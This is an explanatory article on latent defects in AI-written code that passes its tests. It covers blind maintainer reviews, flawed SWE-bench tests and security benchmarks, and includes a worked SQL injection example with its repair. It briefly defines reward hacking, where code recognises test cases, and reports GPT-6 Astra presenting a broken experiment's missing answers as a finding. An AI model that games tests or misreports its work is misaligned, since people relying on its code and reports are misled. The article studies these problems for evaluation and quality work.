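# Latent Defects in AI-Generated Code That Surface After Acceptance

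## What is a latent defect in AI-written code, and when does grading stop?

A latent defect is a fault that is already in software when someone accepts it, but that people notice, or that causes problems, only later. Such defects have always existed, but they matter more now because AI systems write a large share of new code, and because the companies that train these systems and the teams that use them both rely on the same quick check of quality, whether the code passes its tests. Code can pass every test and still contain a security hole or fail on an input that nobody tried. It can also work correctly but have a structure that makes later changes slow and expensive.

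Much of this code comes from coding agents, AI systems that read a project's files, edit them, run commands and submit a finished change. Nobody has measured how much code AI writes across the whole industry, but some estimates exist. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they estimated that agents fully write about 47% of their work code. That figure is rough, because the developers answered in broad bands and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the result, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*.

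### From request to repair

Suppose the owner of an online shop wants to let customers download all their invoices for a chosen month. A developer passes the request to a coding agent, which finds the relevant files in the shop's codebase (all the code behind the site), writes perhaps a hundred new lines and tries them out.

The tests come next. A test is a small program that runs part of the software on an example with a known answer and checks that the result matches. For example, a test might request an invented customer's March invoices and check that exactly three come back. A mature project has hundreds or thousands of tests, together called its test suite, and a server usually runs the suite whenever somebody proposes a change. Developers call the result green if every test passes.

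Passing tests cover only the situations someone thought to test. Suppose new code for downloading a month of data finds the end of the month by adding one to the month's number. A request for March collects everything from the start of month 3 to the start of month 4, so a test for March passes, but a request for December fails because there is no month 13.

Next the agent or the developer opens a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines the change adds and removes and lets colleagues comment. Around this point, many teams also run static analysis, which scans code for known bad patterns without executing it. A reviewer reads the change, may ask for corrections, and then merges it, adding it to the main codebase.

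Once the code is merged and in use, the December fault may appear the next day or go unnoticed until January, when customers start collecting invoices for their tax returns. Someone then has to trace the failure to its cause and write a repair, which goes through the same steps as the original change. If the damage is serious, the team may first revert the original change, removing it from the codebase until a better version is ready.

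Researchers look for signs of defects in a project's history. One sign is code churn, which is code that people rewrite or delete soon after adding it. High churn can mean that the code was wrong the first time or that the requirements changed. Studies also differ on what counts as "soon", so a churn figure means little without its definition.

### The automated grader and the merge

Code is accepted when a program or a person judges it good enough, which can happen at two points. The first is when it passes an automated grader, a program that runs tests on submitted code and returns pass or fail. AI companies use these graders to train models and to score them on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. The grader's tests are often hidden from the model while it works. The second is when a person decides to merge the code. Code that a model writes for a benchmark or during training is usually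 judged only by the automated grader, and then nobody uses it.

A defect that is latent at automated grading can still be obvious to a reviewer. Suppose an agent needs to calculate sales tax for invoices and copies forty lines from the shop's checkout page instead of calling the existing tax function. The tax is correct and every test passes, but a reviewer who knows the codebase recognises the copied code at once and sends the change back.

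The December fault is harder to spot. A careful reviewer might catch it, but many would find "month plus one" reasonable and move on. Faults that depend on how two distant files interact, or on two customers clicking at the same instant, can get past almost any reader, so they are latent at both acceptance points.

How many defects a human reviewer catches depends on the reviewer's time, and coding agents take up a lot of it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. With AI agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of code updates needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. These measures cover what reviewers objected to but not how much they missed.

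Some projects take in too much AI-written code for people to read it all closely. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, a study of some 300,000 AI-written changes in public projects, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) cite a compiler published by the AI company Anthropic. (A compiler translates code into instructions for a machine.) Anthropic's model Claude made 3,957 separate changes to the compiler and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. The researchers argue that thorough human review of everything is unlikely at that pace.

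### The missing variable in firecrawl

Liu and colleagues describe a simple mistake that stayed hidden in Firecrawl, a popular open-source project that collects text from websites. Devin, a coding agent, submitted a commit (a recorded change) whose title describes undoing an accidental change to how the software handles a setting called "cache". But in one procedure, Devin's new code passed along a variable named cache that the procedure never defined.

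Cut down to two lines, with the names changed, the fault looks like this:

```
def summarise_site(address, page_limit):
    return fetch_summary(address, page_limit, cache=cache)
```

The top line names the function and its two inputs, an address and a page limit. The line below passes both on, along with cache, which was never defined. Python raises no error until that line runs, so the file loads normally and the other functions in it work. The program stops only when someone calls this function, with an error message called a NameError.

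A suite of 200 tests might exercise everything in the file except this procedure. All 200 would pass, and an automated grader would return "pass". They would still pass if the same line had a dozen more undefined names, because no test runs that line. A single test that used the procedure would fail every time.

Liu and colleagues do not report which tests ran on Devin's commit or who reviewed it, so we can only guess how the fault got through. It was easy to detect. Static analysis finds undefined names without running the code, and a reader comparing the two lines above could find the fault in a minute. Whether a defect is latent depends on the checks people actually apply, as well as on the defect.

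One of the project's maintainers removed the stray variable 42 days later. The title of the commit that fixed it refers to a different NameError, which appeared when the software loaded, so the maintainer may have found the stray variable while fixing something else. The fault's effect during those 42 days is unclear, and possibly no user ever ran into it. Some latent defects disappear along with the surrounding code before they affect anyone. The procedure in this case serves a feature that turns a website into text files for AI models, and Firecrawl's *Introducing LLMs.txt Generator Endpoint (Alpha)* now gives December 10, 2026 as the date of that feature's removal.

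### Kinds of defect and how they come to light

**Functional defects** make the software stop or give a wrong result on some input or path. The December invoices and the firecrawl variable are both examples. Another comes from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras, where GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. Functional defects usually surface when someone takes the untested path and reports a crash. A wrong result without a crash can last much longer, because nobody looks for the cause until someone doubts the result.

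**Security defects** let an attacker do things the software's owner didn't intend. Ordinary tests rarely reveal them because they check the intended use, which works. In data-formulator, a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that pastes a table name into a database command. The code works with a normal table name, but an attacker who can supply the name can put another command inside it, and the database may run that too. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it. Audits and outside researchers find many such defects, and break-ins reveal others. Once a security defect in widely used software is made public, it usually gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities.

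An insecure pattern can also be harmless when it is merged. In the hysteria2 project, Liu and colleagues found a Copilot commit that ran a fixed system command in an unsafe way. Nobody could exploit it as it stood. If a later change had put a user's text into that command, it would have become a vulnerability, and whoever made the change might not have known.

**Structural defects** leave software working but make it harder to understand or change. Programmers call the small, recognisable ones code smells. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Anthropic's agent Claude Code wrote code that ignores any error while loading a data file, so a damaged file produces no warning. Someone corrected it within hours. Many structural defects never appear on a list of bugs. They become apparent when a job that looked like a day's work takes a developer a week, and even then she may blame the job.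 Static analysis can flag an ignored error or an unused variable, but it mostly can't detect a poor overall design.

**Duplicated code** is a structural defect worth treating separately, partly because researchers can count it. The copied tax calculation in the invoice example does no harm until the tax rate changes. A developer then updates the copy on the checkout page without knowing about the other one, which adds a functional defect because the invoices no longer match what customers paid.

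Technical debt is the broader term for future work created by a choice that meets the present requirement. Like borrowing money, taking on technical debt can be sensible. A team has little reason to tidy a prototype it plans to throw away next month, for example. The debt becomes a problem when nobody knows it exists, or when the prototype becomes the product.

### Where outcome-graded training stops

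Developers train coding models partly by trial and error. In outcome-graded training, the model makes many attempts at a programming task, an automated grader rewards each attempt according to its test results, and the training process makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The grading horizon is the latest point at which an attempt's consequences can affect its reward. Here that is the end of the test run, often minutes after the model has finished. Nobody will use the code in December or change its tax rate before then. If the hidden tests try only March, neither the December fault nor the copied calculation lowers the reward, and training could encourage copying where it is the easier way to pass. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a model earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the test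 examples and returns the expected answers. A latent defect can occur without reward hacking, in a straightforward solution to a task whose tests were too narrow.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims are easy to conflate, but each needs its own evidence: that AI-written code has hidden faults, that it is worse than human-written code, and that training is the reason it is worse.

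The easiest claim to establish is that defects survive acceptance, and the firecrawl commit is one example. To learn how often this happens, researchers have to re-examine code that passed its tests or was merged, using stronger checks. They can write more tests, ask maintainers to judge the code, look for security holes or follow the code for months. This doesn't require human-written code for comparison. Researchers do have to confirm that the faults they find are real, because static analysis also flags sound code.

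To show that AI-written code has more latent defects than comparable human code, a study needs both kinds of code, from similar tasks and under equal scrutiny. These conditions are hard to arrange outside a laboratory. A team may give its agents the routine chores and keep the delicate work for people, so a simple comparison would make the agents look better than they are. Liu and colleagues made no human comparison because developers can use AI without leaving a trace in the project's history, and commits with an AI label may include human edits. The result also depends on whether faults are counted per line or in total. If agents and people make the same number of faults per thousand lines, a team that uses agents to merge twice as much code still takes in twice as many faults. The extra faults are a real problem for the team, but they would not show that the code is worse.

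Even if everyone agreed that AI-written code had more latent defects, it would still be unclear whether outcome-graded training causes them. The defects could also come from the human code that models learn from, which has the same faults, or from the vague requests and partial knowledge of the project that models often work with. The cleanest test would start with identical copies of one model, reward one copy for passing tests and another under a grader that also counts later problems, and then compare the hidden defects in code that passes. Comparing a single model before and after outcome-graded training is simpler, but the results are harder to interpret. This training removes faults that tests can catch, so hidden faults would make up a growing share of those left even if their number never rose.

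## Would maintainers accept AI-written code that passes its tests?

Maintainers would often reject such code. In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which open-source maintainers reviewed AI-written patches (small code changes). Most of the patches had already passed an automated grader. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after the researchers adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some good human work.

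The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, a model receives the report and the project's code from before a human fixed the problem, and writes its own fix. The grader then runs tests the model has not seen, most of them taken from the human fix. AI companies have routinely quoted their models' scores on it as a measure of programming ability.

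### How the blind review worked

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written in earlier benchmark runs by Epoch AI, another research organisation. Of these, 265 had passed the grader. The other 31 had failed, and the researchers used them to check whether the grader was rejecting good patches.

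Each patch appeared as an ordinary pull request in a private copy of the project, and the maintainers accepted it or requested changes as they normally would, without being told who had written it. Hiding the author matters because pull requests labelled as AI-written can fare differently. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers public projects whose code sets up servers and networks. Those projects merged openly agent-written pull requests less often than human ones for nearly every type of change, but unlabelled agent-written changes did about as well as human ones. Reviewers may look harder at labelled work, or developers may supervise unlabelled work more closely. The maintainers in the blind review could still sometimes have guessed the author from the code's style.

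The review differed from ordinary code review in two ways. The researchers asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches because nobody had told the models to write any. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, which normally runs tests and style checks automatically. They knew only that the patches had passed a test-based grader.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

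Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so a rejection can reflect the reviewer as much as the patch. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them but judged them to be about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which suggests that many of the rejections were over final details on which maintainers differ.

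The researchers then divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate at which maintainers accepted human patches. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34 of every 100 issues, for example, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. The grader's scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the grader.

This calculation assumes that the human rejections were noise, that maintainers reject good AI patches at the same rate, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Chance alone could move it by about 13 points either way, and the study's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

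After the adjustment, the grader's scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers', compared with 34.9 points without it. The standard error of the adjusted gap, which is the typical size of the error that chance puts into an estimate, was 2.7 points, so a gap nine times as large is very unlikely to be luck. The 265 passing patches are about 56% of the 475 that five models could have produced for 95 issues. Subtracting 24 points leaves about 32%, so reviewer noise doesn't explain the rejection of a little over four in ten passing patches. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

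To test whether the maintainers were rejecting patches only over minor details, the researchers used a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half of what the grader gave them.

### What the maintainers objected to

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or did not solve the reported problem, which METR calls a core functionality failure. Others solved the problem but broke something else. The mildest category, code quality, covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards. The first two categories are functional defects that the tests missed, and the third is mostly structural. All of these faults were latent when the grader passed the patch, but someone who knew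 the project could catch them by reading the patch.

The mix of reasons varied by model. For each model, the table also gives the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time, once as judged by the grader and once as judged by the maintainers. These lengths are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

| Model | Patches that passed the grader | Task length, by grader | Task length, by maintainers | Reasons for rejection |
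|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | Starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more accepted patches, but also more core failures among those that passed |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Hardly more accepted patches; many moved from failing the grader to failing only on quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models |
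| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

Claude Opus 4 passed the grader more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Most of its gain came from fixes that now worked but were not written well enough to merge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, so code quality can improve along with test scores.

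### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

Between the oldest and newest models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's. If that continued, benchmark scores would become steadily more misleading. But the estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The trend also depends on which models are included. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the gap widened by an estimated 4.1 points a year instead of more, with a standard error of 12.1. That estimate is consistent with anything from the gap shrinking by about 20 points a year to it widening by almost 30. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time. The researchers call the trend weak evidence, and the existence of the gap does not depend on it.

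### One attempt, no feedback

The models had a single attempt at each issue, whereas human contributors had already revised their patches in response to review comments such as "use the existing function here." METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. For the same reason, the study can't show that AI-written code is worse than human code produced under equal conditions, though it does show how much work remains after the tests pass.

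The study also covers only part of one benchmark, with one agent setup, which limits how far its result generalises. The issues are old enough that maintainers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the 68% and make the models look worse by comparison. Reviewers had no continuous integration, which could have made them more cautious or let them miss faults it would have caught. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since.

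In an earlier, smaller comparison by the same organisation, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large, well-maintained projects, and 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points) passed the maintainers' tests. The researchers read 15 of the resulting pull requests and found none that a project could merge without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function.

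Those reviewers were not maintainers of the projects and knew that the code came from an AI. The human-written changes were also much larger, averaging over 500 lines compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In the earlier work, the researchers estimated that a person would need roughly 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing pull request mergeable, while the original jobs had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

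### Tests that accept wrong patches

A maintainer's judgement depends partly on taste, but whether a patch behaves correctly is less subjective. Two groups of researchers ran more rigorous tests on patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. A simple remedy is to run all the available developer tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) did this for patches from three coding tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed the full set of tests.

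They then used a language model to write tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the AI patch, or vice versa. These tests revealed different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. An issue can often be fixed in more than one way, so a difference is not necessarily a fault. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Combining both checks, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect.

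One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. A user had tried to create a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic evaluation was switched off, and got an error because the library wrongly treated the coordinates as imaginary. The human fix repaired the faulty check, while the AI patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The AI patch removed the error and passed the tests, but the library would now accept imaginary coordinates in that mode.

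Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write tests for untested lines of code related to each fix. Then they had a model write deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. They ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents that had passed the original tests, and 2,184 failed, about one in five. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

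The main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked for a new way of passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. With those patches, a password set as a number, such as 12345, would have made the connection fail. This is the same kind of fault as the December invoices.

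The one-in-five figure depends on the new tests being fair, and a model-written test may require behavior that the issue didn't specify. Yu and colleagues required the human fix to pass every test and rewrote tests that depended on details of that fix, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. They also found that SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, needed stronger tests about as often.

### Tests that reject correct patches

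Tests can also fail code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that require details of the human solution. For a problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. A working solution that uses a different name fails before its behavior is tested. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things outside the description. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model that fixes only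 the described bug fails.

OpenAI chose problems that were hard for a strong model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it represents 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% were flawed.

These errors could have distorted the blind review, because METR counted every patch that failed the grader as one that maintainers would reject. If many of those patches were good, the true gap would be smaller. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results, although the researchers had not picked the 31 patches at random.

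OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check too little. Human reviewers named thin testing as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and an AI-assisted audit did so in 4.1%. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches can partly cancel out in a benchmark score, but in real software, rejecting a good patch does nothing to repair a faulty one that was accepted.

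### Judging newer models by hand

Epoch AI has tested much newer models on its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, so only part of the work was programming. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement.

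One failure resembles a latent defect in code. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. The experiment finished without crashing, and GPT-6 Astra presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Recognizing that the setup was wrong took a person who understood the experiment's purpose.

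In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's work. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The result is a little harsh on the models, because Epoch had earlier dropped a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

AI agents have also improved quickly from a low base on paid freelance work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test was first released. Few of these projects are mainly code, so the results are better evidence of the gap between plausible and acceptable work than of software defects.

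### Merge decisions in real projects

The number of agent-written pull requests that real projects merge is a poor guide to how many contain defects, because projects reject changes for many reasons, some unrelated to defects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 agent-written pull requests inspected by hand, concludes that the outcome alone is a poor measure of an agent's performance, because it mixes the agent's failures with the project's way of working. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier hand count in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicated work, and failed builds or tests.

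A merge does not prove quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agent-written changes meant to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown the reviewer that the change worked.

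## How often does working AI-written code contain security holes?

On tasks where a security hole is easy to make, the best coding agents still leave one in more than half of their working code. The security company Endor Labs tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks in September 2026. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that 156 of the model's solutions passed every functional test, and that an attacker could still exploit 89 of them, or 57%. All the tasks rebuild features that human programmers had first written insecurely, so the figure does not apply to AI-written code in general, for which nobody has measured the share.

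### How working code can leak data

Return to the online shop and its invoices. Customer 42 asks for a month's invoices, and the shop's code builds a database query by joining pieces of text:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 42 AND month = '" + month + "'"
```

If the month is March, the database looks for customer 42's invoices with the month "March". It correctly returns three, and the test passes. A test for any other month would pass too.

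But the month comes from the customer's browser, and she can send any text she likes. Suppose she sends `' OR '1'='1` instead of a month. The database then receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 42 AND month = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Her first quotation mark ends the month early, so the database treats the rest of her text as part of the command. The database now returns an invoice if it belongs to customer 42 and has an empty month, or if 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so she receives every customer's invoices. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of database queries. Copilot's database code in data-formulator had the same weakness.

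The repair takes one more line:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 42 AND month = ?"
db.execute(query, [month])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value, and the database never runs that value as a command. A request for March still returns the same three invoices, so the March test passes with both versions. To tell the versions apart, someone has to think of the attack and write a test that sends malicious text.

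Some holes are much harder to see. Haynes describes one in the compiler for Vyper, a programming language. When a program copied an array (a list of values), the compiled code recorded the new length before it copied the contents. The order usually makes no difference, but if the new contents referred to the array itself, a safety check could read the new length too early and allow access past the array's end. Claude Fable 5.1 put the two steps in the safe order. Swapping them would reopen the hole without failing any of the project's functional tests.

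### Rebuilding features that people first got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real Python projects that measures how often agents leave security holes in working code. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review.

The researchers began with more than 20,000 fixes for known vulnerabilities and kept only those that also changed the project's tests. For each remaining fix, they took the version of the project just before it, in which the feature worked but had the security hole. They then had an AI agent delete the feature and write a request describing what it should do, without mentioning the security problem. The agent under test receives this request with the rest of the project and writes the feature again.

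Two sets of tests grade the result. The functional tests, taken from the project before the fix, check that the feature works. The security tests, which the project's developers added with the fix, check for the hole. An average task has about 67 functional tests and between three and four security tests.

Zhao and colleagues checked both sets of tests by running them on the project's old versions. The original, insecure feature had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired feature had to pass both. They also read the security tests by hand and rewrote those that accepted only one way of closing the hole. Otherwise, the benchmark could have failed secure code, just as SWE-bench Verified failed a working solution for not using the name `get_annotation`.

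The study tested four models from 2025, each in three agent setups, with one attempt per task. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent setup produced the most working code. It solved 57.0% of the tasks, but its solutions were both working and secure on only 11.8% of them. That is about 106 working solutions, of which 22 were secure. The highest rate of working and secure solutions for any model and setup was 12.9%, from Gemini 3 Pro.

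In one of the failures, the task was to write the function that checks a password at login in Django, the website framework. Checking a password takes noticeable computing time, and the secure version spends about the same time on a dummy check when an account has no usable password. Claude Sonnet 4's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer every time, but the quick refusal reveals that the account exists. An attacker can time many logins, collect valid usernames, and use them for phishing or for trying stolen passwords.

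The researchers also tried stronger help than the general security reminder the agents had received. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 which kind of weakness to avoid, its secure score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but its functional score fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When they instead asked it to identify likely weaknesses before writing code, its secure score rose to 14.5%, but its functional score fell to 50.0%. *SecureVibe* (2026), which trains models to write safer code, found the same trade-off between security and functionality when it supplied security hints.

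### Newer models on the same kind of task

Endor Labs runs a public scoreboard built on SusVibes, with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. The table gives its results for one older model and five newer ones. The fourth column, the difference between the second and third, shows the latent defects.

| Model | Working code | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
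| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 47.5% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

The newest models write secure, working code far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but they write working code with security holes about as often (fourth column). Claude Fable 5.1 solves many tasks that older models failed, and a good part of that extra working code has holes. A team that merged whatever passed the functional tests would get many more secure features than before and about as many insecure ones.

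*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) explains how Endor Labs produces these scores. The company asks agents to follow good security practice but does not tell them that the code has a history of vulnerability. It excludes a few tasks whose security tests require details nobody is likely to guess. It also removes credit when an agent copied a published fix that it found or remembered from training. Endor Labs confirmed 17 such cases for Claude Fable 5.1, 38 for Claude Opus 5 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Any copying it missed would make the models look better at writing secure code than they are.

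Small differences in the table mean little. Compagna gives Claude Fable 5.1's secure score as 36.9%, while Haynes gives 37.4% on the same day. Haynes's counts imply 179 scored tasks, so the two figures differ by one task. Endor Labs also repeated some tasks ten times and advises readers to allow for an error of two or three points either way. An error of that size leaves the order of the top two models uncertain, but it is far too small to explain the gain since Claude Sonnet 4. Endor Labs sells security products and benefits if buyers worry about AI-written code, although the tasks and the basic method came from university researchers.

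Finding the holes costs more than writing the code. Claude Fable 5.1's full run cost $672 in computing. It produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 are secure, but nobody can tell which ones without checking them all. Haynes estimates that this would cost $7,800 in engineering time, at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour. The half hour is an assumption, and a reviewer might need longer to notice a fault like the one in Vyper, or might miss it.

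### A harder test in seven languages

SusVibes covers only Python, and its results could be peculiar to that language or to its tests. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading agents on 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages. Of these, 115 are public, and security experts built the other 35 from holes found in their own companies' Java code.

Each vulnerability appears in three tasks of different sizes. In the smallest, the agent writes the missing function or functions that had contained the vulnerability. In the next, it rewrites the whole files that contained those functions, and in the largest it rebuilds a substantial part of the project. The instructions describe only what the software should do. In one task, for example, a service runs a system command to connect a storage drive. The agent is told what the command must achieve, but not that a user's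 text could insert an extra command into it.

The security tests attack the running program and check whether the attack succeeds. The researchers wrote them from scratch because many of the existing tests only searched the source code for certain text, so an agent could sometimes have passed them by adding the right comment.

The six agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best secure score, 25.1%, and the others scored between 16.4% and 24.7%. Dividing the best secure score by the lowest functional score gives about one-third, so at least about two-thirds of each agent's working solutions had the hole.

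An agent that avoided a vulnerability once did not always avoid it again. The best agent produced working, secure code at all three task sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. Larger tasks were harder to get working but not harder to make secure, and agents that took more steps did not write safer code. Agents almost never prevented vulnerabilities that depended on an unstated rule, such as who may see a certain record.

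These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities in large projects whose fixes changed many files and lines. Some of the researchers also work for Alibaba's Qwen team, and a Qwen model that helped write the tests and instructions was also one of the models tested. It ranked in the middle, which gives no sign that it benefited.

### Why these scores don't show that people do better

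SusVibes includes only tasks where the original human-written code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests. This selection fixes the human score at 100% on function and 0% on security, so Claude Fable 5.1 easily beats the original programmers on security.

That result doesn't show that the agent writes more secure code than people do, because the benchmark leaves out the features that people wrote securely the first time. Suppose programmers write 1,000 features and leave holes in 50. An agent is tested on those 50 and leaves holes in 30, or 60%. That score doesn't reflect how the agent would do on the other 950 features. If it left holes in 20 of them, its total would be 50, the same as the programmers', but if it left holes in 100, its total would be 130.

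*SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, argues that existing benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison between people and agents. Its 105 C and C++ tasks recreate the situations in which developers introduced vulnerabilities, which brings the agent's starting point closer to the human one. But because every task comes from a human failure, the benchmark can't show how often agents fail where people succeeded. Measuring that would require ordinary tasks, chosen before anyone knew who would get them wrong.

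### Veracode's tests of short functions

Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in 2021 and found that about 40% of its completions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable, according to Wu and colleagues. The security company Veracode now runs the longest series of similar tests, covering more than 100 models.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 coding tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. In each task, Veracode gives a model a comment describing a function to complete, which the model can do securely or insecurely. Veracode gives no instruction about security and checks the code with its own static analysis tool.

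In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average model passed 56% of the tasks, up from 55% in the first report a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 68%. Models built for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and size made little difference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 56%, compared with 51% for other models. Veracode suggests that the extra reasoning acts as a kind of internal code review. Veracode (2025) found a wider gap within one model family, with GPT-5 scoring 70% and its non-reasoning variant 52%.

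In October 2026 Veracode tested 18 models and reported an average of 62%, its first substantial gain. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares the pass rates for each kind of flaw with those from July:

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break an outdated method of protecting data | 87% | 87.4% |
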